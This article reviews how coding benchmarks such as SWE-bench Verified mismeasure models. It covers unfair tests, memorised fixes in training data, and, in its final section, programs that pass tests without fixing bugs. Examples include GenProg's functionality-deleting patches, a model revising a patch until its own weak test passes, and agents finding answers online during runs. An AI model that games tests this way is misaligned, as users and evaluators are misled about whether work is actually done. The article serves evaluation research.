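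## Tests that reject correct programs

Developers usually write a bug fix and its tests together, so the tests only have to confirm that this one fix works. The tests may call a function that the fix introduces, compare an error message word for word, or cover something else the developers changed at the same time. This works inside the project, which has only one version of the fix, but a benchmark uses the same tests to grade other fixes. A correct fix can then fail because it differs in a detail that the task description doesn't include.

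### Two examples from SWE-bench Verified

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

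```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention this function. A model could put the same logic in an existing function, or give the function another name, and pyreverse would still draw the right diagram. But Python would stop at the import line with an error, before running any of the tests in the file. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail this way.

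The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function that finds whole numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder after division by $p$. The function left out the solution $x=0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, as in the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A short check for this case would resolve the issue, but the developers' pull request closed three issues and also made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the task describes only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the other tests.

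Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the original pull requests and discussions. They found 12 tasks like the SymPy one, in which the pull request resolved several issues but the task described only one. In another 12, the person who reported the issue supplied missing details later, in a discussion the model can't see. In 6, the developers fixed a new problem raised in the discussion.

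The pull request and the issue didn't match in a total of 68 tasks (13.6%). That figure is not the rate of false failures, because in 30 of the 68 the developers' own fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, which may have left the tests too weak rather than too strict.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude unfair tests. The developers who screened the candidate tasks for OpenAI in 2024 flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the candidates for various faults but kept the pylint and SymPy tasks.

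By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

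| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The pylint task is OpenAI's example of a narrow test and the SymPy task its example of a wide one.

Each task in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement, includes a written list of requirements and a description of the interface. These can specify names and formats that the tests rely on. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

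OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents explored the codebase, ran tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

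The auditors also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The new name for wide tests reflects that the fault is in the description, which leaves out what the tests check. A third category covers misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth covers low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass rather than rejecting correct ones.

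Low coverage accounts for most of the gap between the two reviews. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the two totals are roughly 25% and 23%. Both could still be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

A later revision of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar figure of 21%. In 141 of the 731 tasks, the main problem was a requirement that the instructions didn't state, and in another 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. The revision repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, but that total of 480 overstates the number of unfair tasks, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop the harness from running unrelated tests.

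One task from Vuls, a security scanner, involved listing the applications on a Mac. The instructions told the model to preserve application names exactly, apart from trimming spaces. For an application whose name the scanner couldn't read, agents used the folder name, `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, though the instructions never said to remove `.app`.

The harness itself also caused false failures. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, any correct solution has to update an example configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own changes to that file, and the harness could not apply those changes once a model had edited the file. It then recorded a failure without testing the program. Conflicts of this kind caused 44 runs to fail across two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

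Dan and colleagues added the missing behaviour to the instructions rather than changing the tests. An engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution then had to solve the new version. The results suggest that the missing information had been the obstacle. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every configuration tried on the old version. All the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18 on the new one. Some of these systems were newer, and tasks chosen because every attempt failed tend to look easier on a second try, but neither effect is likely to explain so large a change.

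### The 83.6% ceiling

Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered flawed. It scored 97.00% on Vals AI's leaderboard, which means it failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A ceiling near that level looked plausible in February 2026, when the record was 80.9%, but 16 models on the leaderboard had scored above 83.6% by September.

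OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which allows that some could be passed. It had selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, and these could include some that o3 solved occasionally.

A test is too strict if it rejects a reasonable solution, but a model may well pass it by writing a different one. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, whose login page had stopped limiting the length of usernames in its HTML. The test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255, so a fix that stores it as the text "255" fails even though it produces exactly the same page. The issue gives no reason to prefer either, so a model passes if it happens to use a number.

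Models can also guess unstated details from the surrounding code or common practice. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each task's description and tests and flag tasks where a reasonable fix could fail. Both flagged four tasks that human reviewers had cleared. One required an exact error message, and another required a list to be in a particular order. Nearly all the leading coding agents passed these four tasks anyway, so they seem to have made the same choices as the developers.

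Guessing helps less when a test contradicts the issue. In pylint-4661, a user asks pylint to store its data in `~/.local/share` instead of its own folder in the home directory, but the hidden test requires a different location, pylint's cache directory. Aggarwal and Hu studied 30 leading submissions, and none passed.

A model can also pass an unfair test by recalling the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

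Newer models pass overly strict tests far more often than older ones. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 45 of the 500 tasks would take a developer more than an hour, and Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged the tests for 26 of these as too strict. The 30 leading submissions, which date from May 2025 to February 2026, solved an average of 16% of those 26 tasks. In Vals AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks, including those 26.

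Part of this improvement could come from better guesses, remembered fixes, or answers found during the run. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to produce the unstated details from the issue alone, with and without access to the codebase, and comparing models released at different times. A detail that a model can supply only with the codebase is probably inferred, while one it can supply without the codebase is more likely remembered, unless it is easy to guess.

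### Rerunning the rejected patches

A failing patch proves little about a test, because the patch may be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, as having tests that were too strict. The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of these tasks and 88% of the rest. The gap was more than 50 percentage points even between tasks with similar estimates of the time needed, so estimated difficulty alone doesn't explain it, though the flagged tasks could be hard in ways those estimates missed.

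Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the tests and graded the old patches again. Claude Opus 5.5 edited each flagged test to remove requirements that the issue left open. For example, it replaced the check for the number 255 with a check that the page's HTML contained the right limit. The researchers accepted an edited test only if the unfixed code still failed, the gold patch passed, and patches that had previously resolved the task still did.

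They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, without breaking anything else. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed.

A weaker test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. 29% of the patches that had failed now passed, and most of these came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of them and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably incomplete fixes of the same kind.

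When the model could leave the tests unchanged, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had patches to rerun and for none of the 79 others. The model was also one of the two judges, so this is weaker support than it seems.

If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 44 on average, so these figures are upper limits. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests instead and rejected an average of 73 previously accepted patches per agent in a similar group of 30. Together, the two kinds of error could make more than 100 of an agent's 500 verdicts wrong.

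### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's audit, Epoch AI published a much lower estimate. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. They started with the 85 tasks that none of five top submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them and found 14 faulty, or 35%. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying that rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

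OpenAI's figure of 59.4% seems to contradict this mostly because it is a share of 138 difficult tasks, not of the whole benchmark, where the same 82 tasks make up 16.4%. To reach 10% of the benchmark at a rate of 35%, Brand and Denain must have counted about 143 tasks as difficult, almost the same number as OpenAI. The rest of the gap is a difference in judgement, since OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 59% of the difficult tasks and Brand and Denain in 35%.

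Brand and Denain found fewer faulty tasks than OpenAI, and it isn't obvious why, because they tried to be strict. They counted one task as faulty because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which many developers would consider part of the same bug. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, and more reviewers usually find more problems. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

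The choice of tasks has such a large effect because unfair tests cause failures, so selecting tasks that models fail picks up unfair tasks along with hard ones. Wang and colleagues applied one standard to all 500 tasks and compared the results with the records of 131 agents. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that 59.4% of all 500 tasks are faulty.

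| Source | Tasks examined | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | Serious flaw in the tests or description | 59.4% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five top submissions failed | Unclear issue or overly strict tests | 35% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Two models agree that a reasonable fix would fail | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | Issue and pull request don't match | 13.6% |

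The number of faults found also depends on how researchers define a fault, even when they examine the same tasks. Wang and colleagues found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give. Aggarwal and Hu counted 78 tasks whose tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as a particular message, order or value.

The lowest figure, 3.7%, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a study of whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code, METR assumed that any patch failing the benchmark's tests was wrong. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 rejected patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the issues.

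With so few issues, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 18%. Auditors check whether the tests would reject some correct fix, including one that no model has written, whereas METR asked whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have real bugs that make it unfit to merge. The maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so they may also have turned down some AI patches that worked.

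METR's choice of projects doesn't seem to explain the low figure. The maintainers in METR's study came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 22 of those 95, or 23%, the same share as in the whole benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu's results are more comparable to METR's when expressed as a share of rejected patches. The 30 submissions failed 3,838 times in total, and the loosened tests would reverse 1,331 of those failures, or 35%. The true share of correct patches among the rejected ones probably lies between METR's 3.7% and this 35%, because maintainers may refuse working code over its style, while loosened tests may accept incomplete fixes.

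## Benchmark answers in the training data

Companies train language models on the same open-source projects that supply SWE-bench's tasks, so a model's training data may include the fixes for the bugs it is tested on. This could raise its score.

### Exposure, memorisation and inflation

Exposure means that a task or its answer was in the training data. Showing exposure requires access to the data or good indirect evidence of what the developers collected.

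A model has memorised an answer if it can reproduce the answer or distinctive details of it. The evidence is output containing details that weren't in the prompt and that a model would be unlikely to guess without having seen the answer.

A benchmark score is inflated if exposure to the benchmark during training made it higher. To measure inflation directly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the benchmark in the training data and once without it, which is far too expensive for a frontier model. Instead, they compare scores on seen and unseen tasks, or on original and altered versions of the same task.

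Exposure doesn't guarantee memorisation, because models can't recite most of their training data. A model that can recite a fix might have been able to fix the bug without remembering the answer. Exposure can also help a model that doesn't recite the fix, as when GPT-5.2 remembered the name of a parameter that a Django test required.

### Searching the training data

The oldest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for benchmark solutions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared the solutions to HumanEval and MBPP with public collections of training text and found substantial overlap. Models did better on tasks whose solutions had close matches, although those tasks may also be common, easy exercises.

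How much of a benchmark is found in training data depends heavily on what counts as a match. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, cite an earlier search that found duplicates of 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for the fixes themselves in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and found 78.9% of them. A search for matching text can also miss reworded copies. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level, even though the usual text filters missed the copies.

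Most companies don't publish their training data, so BenchChecker infers exposure from a model's output and a project's public history. It first tests whether the model has seen the project at all. It finds code that recurs within the project and contains a word that is rare elsewhere, then gives the model the text leading up to that word. If any of the model's continuations contains the word, that is a hit. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would get a hit with probability $P_0$. The chance of at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts is then

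$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0=0.08$, 20 hits in 100 attempts would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is only roughly true for code from one project.

BenchChecker then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If comparing the code doesn't settle this, BenchChecker puts the later code into the buggy version and runs the task's tests.

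The researchers checked the method on open models whose training data they knew. For one of these models, it correctly flagged 98% of the exposed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It also found every project from SWE-bench Verified in the training data of every closed model they tested. The method doesn't involve asking a model about the fix, so it provides evidence of exposure but not of memorisation.

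### Asking the model to recall the answer

OpenAI tested whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question them. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, then had 15 turns to draw details out of a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. It could change its approach after each answer and write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases for details that GPT-5 had given away.

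OpenAI published a striking example from each model but no overall rate, so the probe doesn't show how common memorisation is. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the fix added to Django, which is good evidence that it remembered the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from astropy word for word, but this is weaker evidence because the fix deleted those lines, so a model working on the task would see them in the existing code anyway.

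Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and recited the task description and a corrected pattern for checking usernames. The recited description already contains that pattern. This is strong evidence that the model memorised the task but weak evidence that memorisation inflated its score, because the model would read the same description during a normal test.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) looked for signs of memorization in ordinary attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 tried nine tasks five times each, in separate sessions at temperature 0. On two Django tasks, it wrote exactly the same patch every time, in under six seconds and without any analysis. The patches applied cleanly and passed the tests, although the model had not been shown the codebase. On astropy-13236, the task from OpenAI's example, it analysed the problem and wrote varied patches.

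Song concludes that OpenAI's label was a false positive for that task, but the study used a newer model and didn't ask it to recall anything. Identical patches are also weaker evidence when a bug has one obvious fix. The study's nine tasks can illustrate the difference between recalling an answer and working it out, but they are too few to estimate how often either happens.

The highest published rates come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them to the model one round at a time. The model also received the task's ID but no code or tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. Every model tested showed what they considered clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or the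 tests on more than 18%.

The 65% includes tasks on which the model named only the right file or function. A model that knows Django well might do this for a bug it had never seen. The experiment had no comparison group of new tasks to measure how often that happens, so the 18% is more informative. Some of those cases could also be good guesses, since the later rounds reveal more of the issue.

### Naming the faulty file

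A comparison group is what Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, provide. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it matched any file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified:

| Tasks | All tasks | Tasks whose description contains no file path |
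|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from three of the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Early issues from pandas and PyTorch | 52% | 46% |

No model exceeded 53% on pandas and PyTorch. (For the newer issues, the paper's text gives a range of 50–68% across the models, but its chart shows 43–59%.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and learned the benchmark's projects unusually well. Some of the differences could have other explanations. SWE-bench Verified excludes issues that developers found too vague, so the file should be easier to guess from its descriptions than from those of other SWE-bench tasks. The pandas and PyTorch issues are the earliest available, and a model trained on the current layout of those projects may name a file that didn't exist when the issue was written.

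The results of their second experiment are harder to explain without contamination. They removed the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the models' functions that also appeared in the real code. On SWE-bench Verified, 35.0% of Claude Opus 4's sequences appeared in the fixed code and 28.8% in the buggy code. On newer issues from the same projects, only 18.3% appeared in the fixed code, slightly less than the 20.3% in the buggy code, as one would expect if the model had seen those projects only before the fix.

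Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the file test with two older Claude models and a stricter rule, which required every file in the fix:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, from the issue alone | 65% | 12% | 17% |
| At least one file, from the issue alone | 73% | 43% | 35% |
| At least one file, with a list of the project's files | 84% | 69% | 87% |

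BeetleBox is a collection of bugs from many projects, and SWE-rebench is a regularly updated benchmark built like SWE-bench. The fivefold gap between SWE-bench Verified and BeetleBox in the top row is partly due to the number of files in each fix. Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified change one file, so naming every file usually means naming only one. The bottom row is closest to a real test, where the model can list the files itself, and in that row the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench disappears. Remembered file names are therefore good evidence of familiarity, but they may add little to a score.

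### Scores before and after the training cutoff

If benchmark answers in the training data inflate a model's score, the score should fall on tasks published after the model's training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this comparison possible by collecting programming-contest problems with their publication dates. In one early result, the scores of DeepSeek's coding models fell sharply on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023 onward, while those of several other models were much steadier over the same period.

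The other models matter because newer problems may be harder. Suppose model A falls from 60% to 40% at its cutoff, while model B, which has the same exposure to both sets of problems, falls from 58% to 50%. About 8 points of A's drop could come from harder problems, leaving 12 that exposure might explain. This estimate only works if the change in difficulty affects both models equally. It also relies on cutoff dates that companies report themselves and outsiders usually can't check.

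SWE-bench Verified can't be used for this comparison with current models, because most of its fixes date from before 2023. Comparing it with a newer benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the tasks differ in much more than their dates. For example, GPT-5.4 mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release.

### What happens when the exposed tasks are removed

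Wu, He and colleagues estimated inflation within a single benchmark by removing the tasks BenchChecker had flagged and recalculating the scores of the leading submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms; the largest drop was from 70.4% to 62.1%. On the Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several languages, the drops ranged from 9.9% to 55.9%.

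The remaining tasks are harder, however. For the Claude 4 models, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours made up 8.4% of the original benchmark and 14.4% of what was left. To correct for this, one can take the success rate at each difficulty level among the remaining tasks and average the rates using the original proportions. For the submissions with the smallest and largest drops, this gives:

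| Submission | All 500 tasks | Remaining 174 tasks | Remaining tasks with the original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The relative drops shrink from 5.2% to 1.6% and from 11.8% to 7.5%. The second drop is about as large as chance could plausibly produce with so few tasks, and it is the most extreme of ten results.

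Even this correction may be incomplete. BenchChecker found the projects in every model's training data, so a task from before the cutoff goes unflagged mainly if developers later removed or rewrote its fix. Code that developers keep rewriting may be more complicated, which would make the unflagged tasks harder than others with the same time estimate.

The paper's finding that scores fall by more than 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks is even weaker. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet originally solved 14 of 42 such tasks, and it solved 6 of the 25 that remained. At its original rate it would have solved about 8 of them, so the 28% drop amounts to about two tasks.

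Differences in task difficulty don't explain Llama 4's 55.9% drop on Multi-SWE-bench, because correcting for them makes the drop slightly larger. But the drop is based on few solved tasks. Llama 4 solved 20 of the original 128 tasks and 4 of the 58 that remained, where about 9 would have matched its original rate. Its drop is also the largest of ten, and the next largest is 33.2%.

On SWE-bench Verified, the drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in 2025. Wu, He and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models depend less on memory. Their higher scores could also explain it. A model that solves nearly every task has little room to do worse on the harder ones, so the drop would shrink even if memory had no effect.

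### Disguising a familiar codebase

Researchers can avoid comparing different tasks by changing a task while keeping its difficulty the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a system that disguises a task by rewording the issue, replacing the project's names (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering functions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing the code's behavior. The system translates the agent's commands back to the original names, so the usual tests can still grade the patch. When it reorders or rewrites code, it also checks that the bug is still there and that everything else still works.

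| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model's score, that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue had little effect on any model tested, so only paraphrasing a benchmark's descriptions probably removes little of the advantage from leakage.

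Misleading names could lower scores simply by making code harder for anyone to understand. To check this, the researchers also disguised the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 17.3% of them with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

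The amount of work the model did is more informative. The disguise increased its number of actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names had only made the code harder to read, the two increases should have been closer. Most of the extra work went into finding the right code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

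These drops of 6.0 to 14.4 points reflect both familiarity with a project and any memory of its fixes. Someone choosing a model to work on Django may want the score to include that familiarity, but it overstates how well the model would do on a private codebase.

### Patches that don't look copied

Other benchmarks built from public code show weaker signs of memorisation. OpenAI ran its 15-turn probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

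Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches with the reference solutions in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes tasks in which models reorganise code or write tests. They measured overlap as the share of all distinct added lines that appeared in both patches. For reorganising code, the overlap averaged 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.4. Some overlap is unavoidable in these tasks because moved code counts as added. For writing tests, the average was only 8% to 11%. The researchers say that this doesn't rule out contamination, but they didn't see the cluster of near-identical patches that copying would produce.

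In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a similar check on 60 old bugs in distributed systems, which run across several computers. Of the 155 successful patches that they could compare in detail, 5 contained the developers' fix and another 38 were logically equivalent to it. Among the 53 patches most similar to the developers' fixes, 47 were for six bugs that have few natural solutions. Models did no better on older bugs or on more popular projects, although with so few bugs a modest effect would be easy to miss.

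These checks are good at finding word-for-word copying, but they could miss a model that remembers which file to change, or how the developers approached the problem, and still writes its own code. The results therefore don't contradict the evidence from SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that models haven't memorised these newer benchmarks to the same extent, but they don't show how much other forms of exposure help.

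### What each remedy leaves open

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the remedy that fails to stop it. Their five types, with examples from coding, are:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task or its answer, in any wording | A public copy of the benchmark | Keeping the tasks private or filtering them out of the training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the task | The original pull request | Controlling where the material comes from |
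| Temporal | A later event that settled the answer | Release notes describing the fix | Using tasks that nobody had solved before the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many tasks of the same kind | Endless variants of one contest problem | Altering the tasks and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A fix that the agent finds online | Isolating the run and reviewing its record |

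A **canary string** is a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can recognise them and exclude them from training. OpenAI recommends using one, along with password protection for published datasets. Both methods address only direct contamination, and a canary string works only if every developer filters for it and every copy of the files keeps it. Neither method helps much with SWE-bench, because the original pull requests are on GitHub without a canary string or a password.

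Even if a benchmark is kept private, its answers can still be in the training data if it was built from public code. The 276 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from startups' private codebases avoid that problem. But outsiders can't check private tasks for the unfair tests that auditors found in the public ones, and testing a company's model usually requires sending the tasks to the company's servers.

**Fresh tasks.** A model cannot have learned the particular fix for a task created after its training cutoff, provided the stated cutoff is right. Tasks become less useful with each new model, so people have to keep producing new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that this limits the number of tasks and the range of issues they cover. A new task can also follow a familiar pattern, which is why Angulo and colleagues treat distributional contamination separately.

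**Rewritten tasks.** Altering a task can reveal whether a model depends on familiar wording or names. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring and publishing results for both the original and altered versions, with uncertainty intervals. A fixed set of altered tasks can leak into training data like any other, so Chen, Yang and colleagues generate newly altered tasks for each run. However, the underlying bug stays the same, and a model may still recognise it.

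**Dropping suspicious tasks.** According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its main scores. The remaining tasks may be harder or easier than the ones removed, which is also a drawback of BenchChecker's estimate.

Few published scores come with enough information to judge contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine one evaluation in each of 38 documents, including companies' model reports and benchmark papers. Only 5% of the documents fully described their precautions against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed about what counted, so the percentages are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose that every score come with a statement about each type, and that "unknown" be an acceptable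 answer because evaluators usually can't inspect a company's training data.

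## Overfitting to tests and looking up answers during a run

A program overfits its tests when it passes them but fails in other cases the task covers. Some wrong programs pass weak tests by accident, but overfitting is more likely when a system can run the tests and keep changing its program until they pass. Researchers first measured the problem in automated program repair, before language models could write useful code.

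### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

GenProg, an early repair tool, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It makes random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program. It favours versions that pass more tests, then combines and edits them again until one version passes every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

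Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked GenProg's patches for 55 bugs. They call a patch plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. For 37 of the bugs, none of the patches was plausible, because some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. GenProg had plausible patches for the other 18 bugs and correct patches for only 2.

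Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. If a program crashes in a feature that few tests cover, removing the feature stops the crash. To see how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases. When they reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches, wrong or correct.

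In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, used two independent test suites to measure overfitting. The researchers collected 998 buggy programs from students in an introductory course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignments, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically to cover every branch of the reference solutions. They used GenProg and a similar tool to repair programs against the first suite, then graded the results with the second. The median patch passed all of the first suite and 75% of the second. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. The tools did no worse than the students, who also overfit even though they saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed.

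### The gap between visible and hidden tests

The second suite lets evaluators measure overfitting as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. A program that passes all 40 visible tests and 30 of 40 hidden ones has a gap of 25 percentage points.

Language models also overfit to tests they write themselves. A GitHub issue rarely comes with a test, so many coding systems have the model write one and use it to check the patch. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues tried this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch passed the test the model wrote on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. Some of the failing patches may have been correct, since the benchmark's tests can be too strict.

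The researchers then let Claude revise its patch up to 15 times on the tasks where it had failed Claude's own test. Another 22 patches then passed Claude's tests, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. These tasks were probably harder, so the higher failure rate isn't all due to the revisions. But one Django task shows how a revision can overfit. Claude's new patch displayed stored data correctly if it was valid JSON, a common data format, and otherwise showed the placeholder for an empty value. It passed Claude's test, which had a single, valid example, but failed the hidden test, which included invalid JSON.

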